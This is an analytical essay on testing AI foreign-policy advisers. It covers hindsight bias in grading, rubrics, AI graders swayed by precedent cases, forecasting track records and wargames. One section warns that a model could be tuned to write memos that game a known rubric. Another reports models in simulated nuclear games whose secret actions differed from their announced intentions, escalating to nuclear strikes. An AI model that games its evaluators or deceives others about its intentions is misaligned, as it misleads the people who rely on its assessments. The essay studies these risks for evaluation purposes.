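Suppose an AI adviser, asked for advice as of 21 October 1962, recommends an air strike on Cuba. Graders may mark it too low because they know that the blockade worked, or that Soviet short-range nuclear weapons on the island would have made any invasion after the strike far more dangerous than Washington knew. They can fairly mark a memo down for never considering what American aircraft might have missed, but not for failing to report weapons that were still secret.

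Graders could also mark the same advice too high. Someone who knows that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles may conclude that he would also have accepted an air strike. A memo that asserts without evidence that the Soviet Union won't retaliate then seems perceptive. Acheson's argument can have a similar effect. A grader who thinks the blockade succeeded by luck may think better of an air strike, even though that luck doesn't show how dangerous an air strike would have been.

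### A marking scheme and who should use it

Pozniak and Sania argue that because the results of foreign policy often can't be verified, evaluators should examine the intermediate steps and logic of an AI system's work. They want evaluations to reward systems that bring out trade-offs and preserve uncertainty. For the Cuban missile crisis, a rubric along those lines might look like this.

| What to grade | Full marks | No marks |
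|---|---|---|
| Options | Compares a private approach, a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, and says what each gives up | Compares the recommended option only with doing nothing |
| Evidence | Deals with facts that count against the recommendation, such as the missiles that a strike would miss | Uses only facts that support it |
| Probabilities | Gives a number for Soviet retaliation under each option, with reasons | Says "serious risk" |
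| Plans for being wrong | Names an early sign of failure and what to do if it appears | Assumes the plan will work |

Testers should fix the rubric and its weights before they read any answers. Ideally, the rubric's author should not know how the crisis ended, since knowing it changes which facts seem relevant. For Cuba, testers would give the author a disguised case file. The government that will use the adviser should have a say in the weights, because they are partly a political choice. Pozniak and Sania note that governments pursue security, legitimacy, economic advantage and their own political survival at the same time. The main drawback of a fixed rubric is that it may give no credit for an excellent idea that nobody expected. Testers can reserve a few marks for such ideas and require a written reason for awarding them.

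The graders should also not know which crisis they are reading about. This is fairly easy with an obscure dispute, but for the Cuban missile crisis it again requires a disguise, with all its drawbacks.

Where graders don't know the crisis, the tester can check them by copying Fischhoff's design. Some graders read that the crisis ended peacefully, some that it ended in war, and some read no ending. The difference between the average marks of the first two groups measures outcome bias. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, an 80 percent chance of detecting it takes roughly

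2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

graders in each group. An effect as large as the 1.10 in the bypass case would take 13 in each group, but one of 0.39 would take about 103. A small panel could therefore easily miss a bias of ordinary size. This check also involves deceiving the graders, and the tester should tell them the truth afterwards.

Only the marks from graders who read no ending should count towards the score. Averaging the marks from graders who read good and bad endings would cancel out the biases only if a peaceful ending raised marks as much as a war lowered them, and nobody knows whether it does.

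### Several graders and some real memos

At least two graders should mark each memo independently, so that the tester can measure how far they agree. Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 memos includes a real plan for being wrong, and they agree on 80. If each says yes to 70 of the memos, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

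(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A low figure means that the rubric is too vague or the graders need practice. A high figure doesn't prove that the marks are right, because three historians who all know that the blockade held may agree for that reason.

Extra graders add a lot of work to the test. If three people each spend 45 minutes on every memo, and there are four memos for each of 80 crises, the grading takes 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work for one person. That doesn't include the time spent reading the case files.

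Some of those memos should come from officials who were there. On 17 October 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, wrote to Kennedy that an attack would probably bring Soviet reprisals somewhere such as Turkey or Berlin. His letter contains no hindsight because he wrote it during the crisis. The tester can retype such documents, cut them to the length of the adviser's memo and mix them in without saying who wrote what.

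The most useful comparison is between an AI adviser's memo and an official's memo that recommend the same option. If both recommend the blockade, a grader who favours it because it ended peacefully should favour both memos, so that bias can't easily explain a difference between their marks. But the adviser may be repeating from memory historians' reasons that no official had in 1962, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

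This step also has drawbacks. There may be few suitable memos from obscure crises, shortening a memo can weaken its argument, and a historian may recognise Stevenson's letter. Graders may also guess which memo came from a machine, so the tester should ask them which one they think it was, then compare the marks given by those who were right with the marks given by the rest.

### Marks for good writing

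Grading the reasoning can reward an adviser for writing well rather than thinking well. A language model can support almost any recommendation, including a terrible one, with four options, a probability for each and a contingency plan. If developers know the rubric, they can train the model to write memos that fit it. The grader sees only the memo, which may not reflect how the model arrived at its recommendation.

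Testers can check what the marks measure by planting memos with known faults. The tester takes a good memo and changes one important step, for example by assuming that an air strike would destroy every missile, while keeping the prose polished. The tester also rewrites the original memo in clumsy sentences, keeping its reasoning intact. If graders prefer the polished memo with the error, their marks mostly reflect style. Planted memos take time to write, and each takes as long to mark as a real one.

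Testers can also use the paired versions of a disguised crisis, in which the decisive facts differ. If the adviser recommends a blockade in both and defends it equally well each time, the quality of its arguments shouldn't count for much.

The tester should also give any checkable forecasts in a memo a separate Brier score, since a well-argued memo can still contain bad ones.

### AI graders

A language model could do the 720 hours of marking. But its training text also describes how the missile crisis ended, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that telling it to ignore the ending won't be enough to keep hindsight out of its grades.

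An AI grader's judgement can also depend on the outcomes of other cases. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models decided refund and insurance requests under written policies. The experiment used 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each request came with three similar past cases and their recorded decisions. One request was for a refund on a computer game that the customer had played for three hours, beyond the two-hour limit for a guaranteed refund. DeepSeek approved it in none of six tries when the past cases recorded denials, and in all six when the same cases recorded approvals.

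Across the 65 requests, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna by 32.7 points. In a separate run on invented policies, the effect was 55.1 points when DeepSeek answered without reasoning and still 37.5 points when it reasoned first. The effect depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When they resembled a different request under the same policy, it was only 9 points.

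The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the recorded decisions removed, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when they were shown alongside cases that deserved approval than alongside cases that deserved denial. The requests may have looked weaker beside the deserving cases. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers would have approved, so it wasn't simply a correction towards the right answer.

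The experiment doesn't test outcome bias directly, because the models saw what somebody had decided in a similar case but not how the decision turned out. But it does resemble having an AI grader mark a series of memos about one crisis, since the memos have a lot in common and the grader's earlier marks may still be in its context. Yao and colleagues also cite Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that an earlier score for the same item influenced AI judges, and Chen and colleagues, who found that documents got lower scores when they came after highly relevant ones.

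The tester should therefore start a new session for every memo and leave out earlier marks and the decisions made in other crises. Yao and colleagues found some support for this. When they reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, DeepSeek's approvals shifted by 18.3 points in the direction of the errors, compared with 2.9 points when they left the decisions out. When they concentrated the errors in the most similar cases, the shift was 40.2 points with the decisions included and still 16.7 points without them.

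AI graders do have one advantage over people, because a model normally keeps no memory between sessions. The tester can give the same grader the same memo with a peaceful ending, with a war and with no ending, whereas Baron and Hershey's students often remembered their earlier ratings. The crisis needs to be invented or well disguised, because a model that recognises the Cuban missile crisis will also identify the war ending as false. If the marks change with the ending, the tester has measured that grader's outcome bias and can look for a better grader. If they don't, people should still mark a random sample of the same memos, because the AI may still give higher marks to polished prose.

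## Judging a claimed track record: earlier political forecasting systems

A government choosing an adviser may rely on the vendor's claimed record, with a figure such as "90 percent accurate", instead of running its own test. The value of that figure depends on who chose the cases, whether anyone recorded the predictions beforehand, what the results were compared with, who graded the answers and whether an outsider can repeat the work. Political scientists were publishing forecasts and accuracy figures decades before language models existed, and outsiders have examined two of their systems in detail.

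### A model of bargaining

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita forecasts decisions with a computer model of bargaining that the CIA has used. Both his critics and his admirers cite a hit rate of 90 percent. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011) reconstructs from his papers how the older version of the model works.

The model uses three numbers for each participant in a dispute. Position is the outcome the participant wants, on a numerical scale. Capability is its influence over the issue, and salience is how much it cares. One of his published examples is about how many years the European Community would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Multiplying capability by salience gives each country a weight, which for Germany is 0.16 × 80 = 12.8.

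| Delay wanted | Countries | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Germany, Netherlands, Denmark, Luxembourg | 24.8 |
| 7 years | Greece, Belgium, Ireland | 9.3 |
| 10 years | United Kingdom, France, Italy | 33.6 |

The model first finds the date that would beat every other in a weighted vote. Here that is 7 years, the weighted median. Each country then considers challenging each of the others. Its chance of winning, *P*, is its share of the support from all the countries that prefer one side. If Germany challenges the United Kingdom, *P* is 24.8/(24.8 + 33.6), or 42 percent, because the countries in the middle are equally far from both. The expected gain from a challenge is

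*s*[*PU*(win) + (1 − *P*)*U*(lose)] + (1 − *s*)*U*(win) − *U*(no challenge).

Here *s* is the opponent's salience as a fraction. The formula includes it because an opponent that cares little will probably give way without a contest. Each *U* measures how good a result is for the challenger, adjusted for its willingness to take risks. If both countries expect to gain, they are in conflict. If they agree that one has the advantage, the other gives up some or all of its position. Each country accepts the best offer it gets and moves accordingly, and the process repeats.

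Bueno de Mesquita predicted a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate slightly longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on experts' political forecasts, has objected that the model may do no more than averaging does. In this example it did better than both the plain average of the ten positions, which is 6.7 years, and the weighted average, which is 7.4.

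### What the 90 percent counted

The 90 percent figure comes from articles by Stanley Feder, who spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) gives more of Feder's results. The model predicted the right direction about 90 percent of the time, but so did the experts who had supplied its numbers. The model predicted the exact outcome about 60 percent of the time, about twice as often as the experts.

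The famous figure therefore gives a buyer no reason to prefer the model to the experts, but the 60 percent figure does, if the grading was sound. The grading required a judgment about how close counts as exact, since neither 8.35 nor 9.05 equals 8.83. Feder also reported that the model was right whenever it disagreed with the experts, but we can't tell how impressive that is without knowing how often they disagreed.

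Tetlock compared a 90 percent accuracy rate reported on its own to forecasting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita responds by listing some of the questions, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions are not easy in general, but their difficulty depends heavily on when they were asked, and the CIA declassified them without the years. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, and forecasting its failure was much easier on the third day than on the first. A list of examples also doesn't show how many other questions there were.

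Bueno de Mesquita's printed predictions are better evidence. In 1984 he wrote that the contest to dominate Iran was between Khamenei and Rafsanjani, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. Bueno de Mesquita says that journals and books published or accepted hundreds of such forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Citing only the Iranian success has the same weakness as reporting only the best of many trials, but an independent reviewer could collect and grade all the forecasts.

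### Tests against rivals

Bueno de Mesquita agrees with Tetlock that a forecasting method should compete with other methods as well as with experts. His model did well on European Union decisions in a 1994 comparison, but rival models did better in a larger one in 2006. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011) reports that a new version of his model beat its competitors in most tests on European Union data. By his account, these were the 2006 data, so the outcomes and the rivals' scores were already in print when he tested the new version. A win on fresh decisions would be more convincing, even if he didn't fit the model to the published results.

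He also gave the new version 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it forecast how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. He compared its forecasts with a rule that predicted no change. The rule had the smaller average error in the 1980s, but the model did better on almost every measure after 1990.

He points out that neither forecast used any information from after 1980. That is true of the data but not of the model's design. One input, a country's flexibility, came from a theory published in 2009, by which time he knew that the Cold War had ended and that many dictatorships had fallen. He also had to decide that one round of bargaining would stand for one year. And "nothing will change" is a weak baseline for 28 years in which democracy spread. A rule that every country becomes slightly more democratic each year would have been harder to beat.

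### Trying to repeat it

Bueno de Mesquita has not published his code, which belongs to his former firm, but has said that his papers contain enough mathematics for anyone to build a close approximation. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, found that the papers contradict one another in places, and found no published account of how Bueno de Mesquita turns interviews with experts into numbers.

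With some guesswork, they largely reproduced the car emissions example. On two of his three graphs, they placed every country they could compare in the correct quarter. The third matched only if they assumed he had mislabelled Luxembourg's graph as the Netherlands'. They calculate that random placement would almost never do so well, but they could also try different readings of the papers until one fitted.

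One choice was the probability that an opponent stays put if nobody challenges it, which some papers set at 1 and others at 0.5. Setting it at 1 reproduced the graphs, while 0.5 moved Greece and Belgium into different quarters. With either value, the results for his 1997 example were very different from the published ones.

The forecast also did not stabilize. In their version, the median delay was 8.4 years after the first round of bargaining and 9.9 years after each of the next four. It then fell to 7.4 in round 6 before rising to 8.8 in round 7 and 9.6 in round 8.

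Someone who already knows that the real delay was 8.83 years can stop the model at round 7 and report a near-perfect forecast. Stopping at round 6 gives 7.4 years, which is no better than the weighted average. The track record of such a model means very little unless the stopping rule was fixed in advance.

Small changes to the inputs can matter just as much. Two experts could easily differ by 10 points on Greece's salience. If the expert had rated it at 60 instead of 70, the 7-year group's weight would have fallen from 9.3 to 8.5, and the starting median would have jumped from 7 years to 10.

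Scholz and colleagues concluded that it would be premature to build software on Bueno de Mesquita's model. They may have misread the model, and their results don't apply to the version he introduced in 2009. But as long as the code is private, outsiders can't tell whether a fault is in the model or in the reconstruction.

### Eighty percent accuracy, 7 percent of alarms

The State Failure Task Force began in 1994 at the request of Vice President Al Gore. The CIA paid for it, and academics did most of the work. It later became the Political Instability Task Force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents its best-known model, which forecasts civil wars, collapses of democracy, state collapses and genocides two years ahead.

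Such events began in only 1.9 percent of the roughly 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003 (a country-year is one country in one year). Because they are so rare, the Task Force used the matched case-control design that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. For each country that became unstable, it randomly chose three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, the Task Force compared its data from 1967 with the 1967 data of three stable African countries.

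The model used only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Partial democracies split between hostile factions were most at risk of instability. The model correctly classified 80.3 percent of the 117 onsets of instability and 81.8 percent of the 351 stable cases.

It is easy to take this to mean that an alarm from the model has an 80 percent chance of being right. Suppose that 2 percent of countries will fail, and that the model catches 80 percent of the failures and correctly clears 80 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 countries, 20 will fail and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 that will stay stable. The share of alarms that are right is

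16 / (16 + 196) ≈ 7.5 percent.

The Task Force's own figures are almost the same. Goldstone and colleagues ranked every eligible country by risk in each year from 1995 to 2004 and treated the riskiest fifth as alarms.

| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

Of the model's 251 alarms, 18 (about 7 percent) were right. It classified about 81 percent of country-years correctly. Someone who always answered "stable" would have been right about 98 percent of the time but would have missed all 21 collapses. A list that covers a fifth of the world and includes 18 of 21 coming collapses is useful to an intelligence agency deciding where to send its analysts, but because most of its alarms are false, it would be a poor reason to evacuate an embassy.

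This test was also less of a forecast than it looks. Goldstone and colleagues ask how an analyst would have done "had this model in hand in 1994", but the model did not exist then. Although they calculated each input's weight using only data from before the year they were forecasting, they had chosen the four inputs, after trying many others, on data that ran to 2003 and included 17 of the 21 collapses. The model put three of the other four collapses in the riskiest fifth, a result that is encouraging but based on only four cases.

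The Task Force's comparison with a rival set of variables is more informative than its accuracy figure alone. On the same cases, the Task Force's variables classified about 82 percent correctly, while those from a well-known study of civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin classified about 71 percent correctly. The Fearon and Laitin variables were designed for civil wars, but they did no better when the test covered only civil wars.

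### When 72 percent should have been 11

King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, examined an earlier version of the model. They were independent of the Task Force, whose members gave them the data. They found that the model's reported probabilities came straight from its case-control sample, in which failures were far more common than in the real world.

The correction is simple if we use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

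odds in the world = odds from the model × (odds of failure in the world / odds of failure in the sample).

In a sample with three stable countries for every failure, the odds of failure are 1 to 3. If the real odds are about 1 to 63, correcting the model's estimates means dividing its odds by 21. King (2005), in *State Failure*, gives two examples. The Task Force had put Brazil's risk of failure at 72 percent, or odds of 2.57. Dividing by 21 gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of 11 percent. The same correction lowers Somalia's risk from 45 percent to 4 percent.

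The correction divides all the odds by the same number, so the order of the countries stays the same. The model could therefore be good at picking out the riskiest countries even though its probabilities were several times too high. A leader could have used it to compare Brazil's risk with Somalia's, but its probabilities would have badly misled a leader deciding whether to prepare for a collapse in Brazil.

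The correction also revealed that the Task Force had in effect treated missing a failure as about 60 times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody seems to have chosen that ratio deliberately. The Task Force classed a country as a coming failure if its reported probability was above 26 percent, which corrects to about 1.6 percent, and a threshold that low makes sense only with a ratio of about 60. King and Zeng remark that people who live in the countries at risk might think 60 too low, and they suggest asking policymakers. The later model sets its threshold so that the two error rates are equal, which also determines how the two errors are weighed without asking the leader.

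King and Zeng called the Task Force's data the best in existence, and their dispute with the Task Force improved its work. Goldstone and colleagues used King and Zeng's method to adjust for how rare instability is. They also tried neural networks, which King and Zeng had recommended, but found these did little better than their own simple model.

The same mistake could easily happen in a test of an AI adviser. Suppose a developer adjusts an adviser on a set of crises, half of which ended in war, while only one in 50 real crises does. If its forecast for a new crisis is an 80 percent chance of war, dividing the odds of 4 to 1 by 49 corrects for the difference and gives a chance of about 7.5 percent.

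### Forecasts published in advance

The most direct way to keep hindsight out of a record is to publish every forecast before the event. ViEWS, a project of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, does this for armed conflict. Anyone can score its old forecasts, including the false alarms, and the researchers can't omit a month of poor forecasts without anyone noticing.

Even published forecasts need to be compared with a simple forecast of "no change". Most countries at peace this month will be at peace next month, so a system can get an excellent average score by predicting more of the same. Bueno de Mesquita's own model did worse than "no change" for most of a decade. A buyer should ask how a system did in the months when a war began or ended, and how many false warnings it gave. The same applies to ICEWS, the crisis early-warning system that the American military's research agency, DARPA, funded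 from 2007 to 2015. A single accuracy figure for such a system means little without the number of quiet months in the test.

### A vendor with a language model

Suppose a company says that its AI adviser "predicted 18 of the last 21 major crises". The Task Force could have said the same, but it also raised 233 other alarms, so a buyer should ask how many other alarms the adviser raised. Most of the buyer's remaining questions also apply to earlier forecasting systems, but several are harder to answer for a language model.

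| Question | The old fault | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases? | The seller shows its successes. | The famous crises it likes to show are also the ones the model remembers best. |
| Did anyone record the predictions beforehand? | The designer knew the outcomes when choosing the inputs. | The outcomes are in the model's weights as well. |
| What was the comparison? | The seller picks a weak rival, or none. | The test also needs the same model without the case file, to show how much it can answer from memory. |
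| Who graded the answers? | The seller or a satisfied customer did. | The grader may be another model that knows the ending. |
| Can anyone repeat it? | The code is secret. | The provider may change or withdraw the model, and the same prompt can produce a different answer. |

The second row shows the biggest change. Bueno de Mesquita knew the Cold War had ended when he designed his 1980 test, but his equations contained nothing about it, and an outsider with the code could have checked what each input did. Nobody can inspect a language model's weights this way.

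Language models also write long answers, which makes it easier for the seller to claim a correct prediction. Bueno de Mesquita's model produced a number of years, which anyone could compare with the actual outcome of 8.83. A ten-page memo may mention a blockade, a coup, sanctions and a negotiated settlement, and the seller can later quote whichever part came true. So the buyer should accept only predictions that came with a probability and a deadline.

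The simplest protection is to have the vendor give the buyer dated forecasts from a fixed version of the adviser before the sale, and have someone else grade all of them when the deadlines pass. However, large crises are too rare for a short trial. The Task Force counted only two or three new episodes of instability a year worldwide, so a one-year trial on that question would give the buyer only two or three chances to see the adviser predict one. The trial has to include questions about more frequent events, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month, although skill at those may not carry over to rare crises.

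## What success on past crises says about unprecedented ones

Suppose an AI adviser has passed a test on 80 past crises. Neither the adviser nor the graders knew the outcomes, and it beat the government's own staff. Then the government learns that AI agents in a rival's laboratory are designing their own successors. The president asks the adviser whether to propose talks, sabotage the laboratory's data centre or speed up research at home. To trust the answer because of the test score, the president has to accept three claims.

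1. The score measured general abilities, such as weighing evidence, and not just familiarity with certain kinds of crisis.
2. A crisis over advanced AI mainly requires those same abilities.
3. The adviser will use them in the same way when the request is real and the subject is AI.

A clean historical test supports the first claim but gives little evidence for the other two, because no crisis on the list concerned advanced AI and nobody was going to act on the adviser's answers.

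### The case for trusting the record

Much of a crisis over AI would be familiar. The rival's leaders would still worry about looking weak, and intelligence reports would still contradict one another and arrive late. An adviser that gave the right weight to one detailed report from Havana, after 211 false ones, should also be able to weigh reports about data centres.

Every crisis is new in some way. Nobody had dealt with Soviet missiles in Cuba before 1962, but much of Kennedy's problem was old. He had to work out what another leader wanted and what that leader would do if cornered. If an adviser reads adversaries well across 80 crises that involved different weapons and took place in different decades, the most likely explanation is general skill. The president has to take advice from somebody, and human advisers have no record in crises over advanced AI either.

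### The case against

Calibration may not carry over to unprecedented crises, because it depends on comparable cases. If a developer has adjusted an adviser on a set of crises in which war is more common than it really is, a tester needs the real frequency of war to correct the adviser's probabilities. Nobody knows how often a government retaliates after someone sabotages its AI laboratory, so a tester can't make the same correction for that kind of crisis.

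Advice that worked in past crises could fail in a faster one. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing the blockade, and a blockade works partly by giving the other side time to think. If AI agents can do weeks of work in a day, a pause may help whichever side controls them.

The agents may also be actors in the crisis. A threat could frighten Khrushchev, and he could order his ships to turn round, but the same threat may have no effect on software, and its owner may be unable to recall it. No one would know exactly what the agents could do, either. Analysts could estimate the range of the missiles in Cuba from photographs, but a photograph of a data centre reveals very little about the abilities of the model inside it.

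### Scoring the first of a kind

Testers can partly check whether an adviser stays skilled in unprecedented crises by scoring it separately on past crises that were the first of their kind. Historians would identify these before the test by counting the comparable cases officials could have cited at the time. The Berlin blockade of 1948 would have very few, since the nuclear age was three years old. The 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union would also qualify, because two nuclear-armed states had never fought each other directly. If the adviser does much worse on such crises, a leader has good reason to distrust it in a crisis over AI.

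New kinds of crisis are probably harder for everyone, so people should answer the same questions, and the tester should compare how far each side's scores fall. There are also few such crises. Suppose that 12 of the 80 are firsts, and that the adviser's average Brier score varies between crises with a standard deviation of 0.15. The smallest difference that the test would detect 80 percent of the time is about

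2.8 × 0.15 × √(1/12 + 1/68) ≈ 0.13.

An adviser with an average Brier score of 0.15 on ordinary crises could average 0.25 on crises that were the first of their kind, which is no better than always answering 50 percent. The test would fail to detect this difference more than 40 percent of the time.

A bigger problem is that these crises were new to the leaders, whereas a current model has been trained on decades of writing about nuclear deterrence, much of it by people who had studied Berlin and Cuba. Even if a tester could remove the model's knowledge of how those crises ended, the theory that came out of them would remain, and nobody has written the equivalent books about crises over advanced AI.

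A time-sliced model avoids this. The version of Ranke-4B whose text stops in 1946 could have read about Hiroshima but not about any later confrontation. A tester could compare its forecasts for Berlin in 1948 with its forecasts for more ordinary disputes of the same years. That would be a fair test of how the model handles novelty, but the model is too weak to represent a modern adviser. If a strong modern model performed worse on novel crises, that would be a real warning, but finding no drop would be only mildly reassuring.

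### A war followed day by day

Live tests avoid the problem of memory, and Paleka and colleagues call them the gold standard for evaluating forecasters. The Iran war of 2026 allowed something close to a live test.

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on a war that began after the models' training cutoffs. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from just before the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they gave the models news reports published up to then, starting with the most recent, and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. They kept overlapping and contradictory reports from different outlets, so the models faced some of the noise that a hand-picked case file leaves out.

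The score was one minus the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5. The models averaged 0.72.

| Subject of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Attacks on oil and gas, and their economic effects | 0.79 |
| The outbreak of the war and Iran's retaliation | 0.74 |
| The war's spread, nuclear sites and ground troops | 0.67 |
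| Iran's new leadership and signs of a ceasefire | 0.67 |

The score of 0.72 is hard to judge because Li and colleagues report no human scores on the same questions. Some questions were easy, such as whether attacks on tankers could cause significant volatility in oil prices. On three questions asked after Israel's ground invasion of Lebanon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.35, worse than always answering 50 percent. Before the first strikes, all the models expected a fairly quick and clean resolution. Once the war had spread, they moved towards predicting a long conflict that would end in exhaustion.

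The test also involved some hindsight, because Li and colleagues picked the 11 moments afterwards, partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. They also quote an answer for 28 February that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their own timeline puts on 3 March. Either the news files gave the model later news or the quotation is in the wrong place.

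If the pattern in the table holds elsewhere, an adviser would be better at forecasting what a chip embargo would do to prices than at judging whether a rival would treat sabotage as an act of war. The political questions may simply have been harder, though. A study like this can show how an adviser's judgments change as real news arrives, when its training data doesn't include the outcome. A backtest can cover many crises instead of one, and the outcomes are settled years after each crisis. Li and colleagues had to score some events as not having happened even though they could still have happened later.

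### Forecasting against people

AI forecasts on live, ordinary questions have improved quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Mantic, a forecasting company, has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

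Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, though the firm has an obvious interest in the answer. As recently as April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had superforecasters ahead of the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions taken from prediction markets. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. He nevertheless thinks that AI systems are now close to skilled people, which he didn't think a year earlier.

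On market questions, forecasters can also do well by copying the current market price, which ForecastBench gives them and which already combines many people's judgements. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than that price. After allowing for the number of forecasters, it found that none had reliably beaten the price, including the superforecasters. An adviser in a secret crisis would have no market price to copy.

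The questions also differ from a president's. In an early version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and followed a few templates. A president needs answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if he orders a blockade. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people.

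Some evidence suggests that practice on past questions helps with future ones. Hindustan Times describes companies rerunning their systems on old questions, with snapshots of the information available at the time, to see which changes improve the forecasts. Some of these companies then did well in live tournaments, though the report doesn't show how much the practice contributed. Backtest results can also be better than live results. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that appeared to match superforecasters in a backtest, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111, while people still led the live leaderboards.

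A live tournament therefore gives better evidence of forecasting skill than a backtest, but mostly on ordinary events. A backtest can include confrontations between nuclear powers, while a tournament might run for decades without one.

### Nuclear games between models

Researchers can stage exercises without waiting for a real crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

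At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

This doesn't mean the same models would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of crises. Under the rules, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. Random accidents also made some nuclear actions more severe than the model had chosen, including both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war.

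The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a test of advisers. The scenario set a time limit in some games but not others. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models, but it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game with one. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all six of its wins falling in the eight deadline games would be 28/924, or about 3 percent. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

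For the first 18 turns of one game, GPT-5.2's actions were milder than the ones it announced. Gemini cited this record when it predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on turn 19, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear strike. The prediction failed because the approaching deadline had changed the conditions. A president who trusts an AI adviser because of its record makes the same kind of inference as Gemini did.

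Payne's games can show how a model behaves when an opponent reacts, bluffs and faces a time limit, whereas in a backtest the model usually gives one answer at a time. The games may also be closer to a crisis over AI in one respect, because models had to predict other models. But they can't show whether an adviser understands a real government. Payne deliberately gave the states a Cold War flavour, and says that completely unfamiliar states would test a different question that is arguably less relevant to policy. That question may still be the more relevant one for a crisis with no precedent.

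### A survey of leanings and an exercise in the Arctic

*AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested models on 400 scenarios with more than 60,000 question-and-answer pairs written by scholars of international relations. Some widely used models leaned much more towards escalation than others. All of them were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The models date from around early 2025, so current ones may lean differently.

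With that many questions, CSIS could detect a tendency that a backtest on 80 crises would probably miss. A leader who knows that an adviser leans towards escalation can allow for it. But that tendency isn't necessarily an error, and the benchmark can't show whether escalation would have been a mistake in a particular crisis. A backtest can at least check the adviser's forecast of how the opponent responded.

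In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested whether AI could play an adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise, in which 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Over five turns, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, cut energy exports, invented legal claims and staged media footage. These moves split the NATO side over how to respond.

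The participants and four outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic but thought the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything wildly disproportionate. Wolfe attributes some of this caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy.

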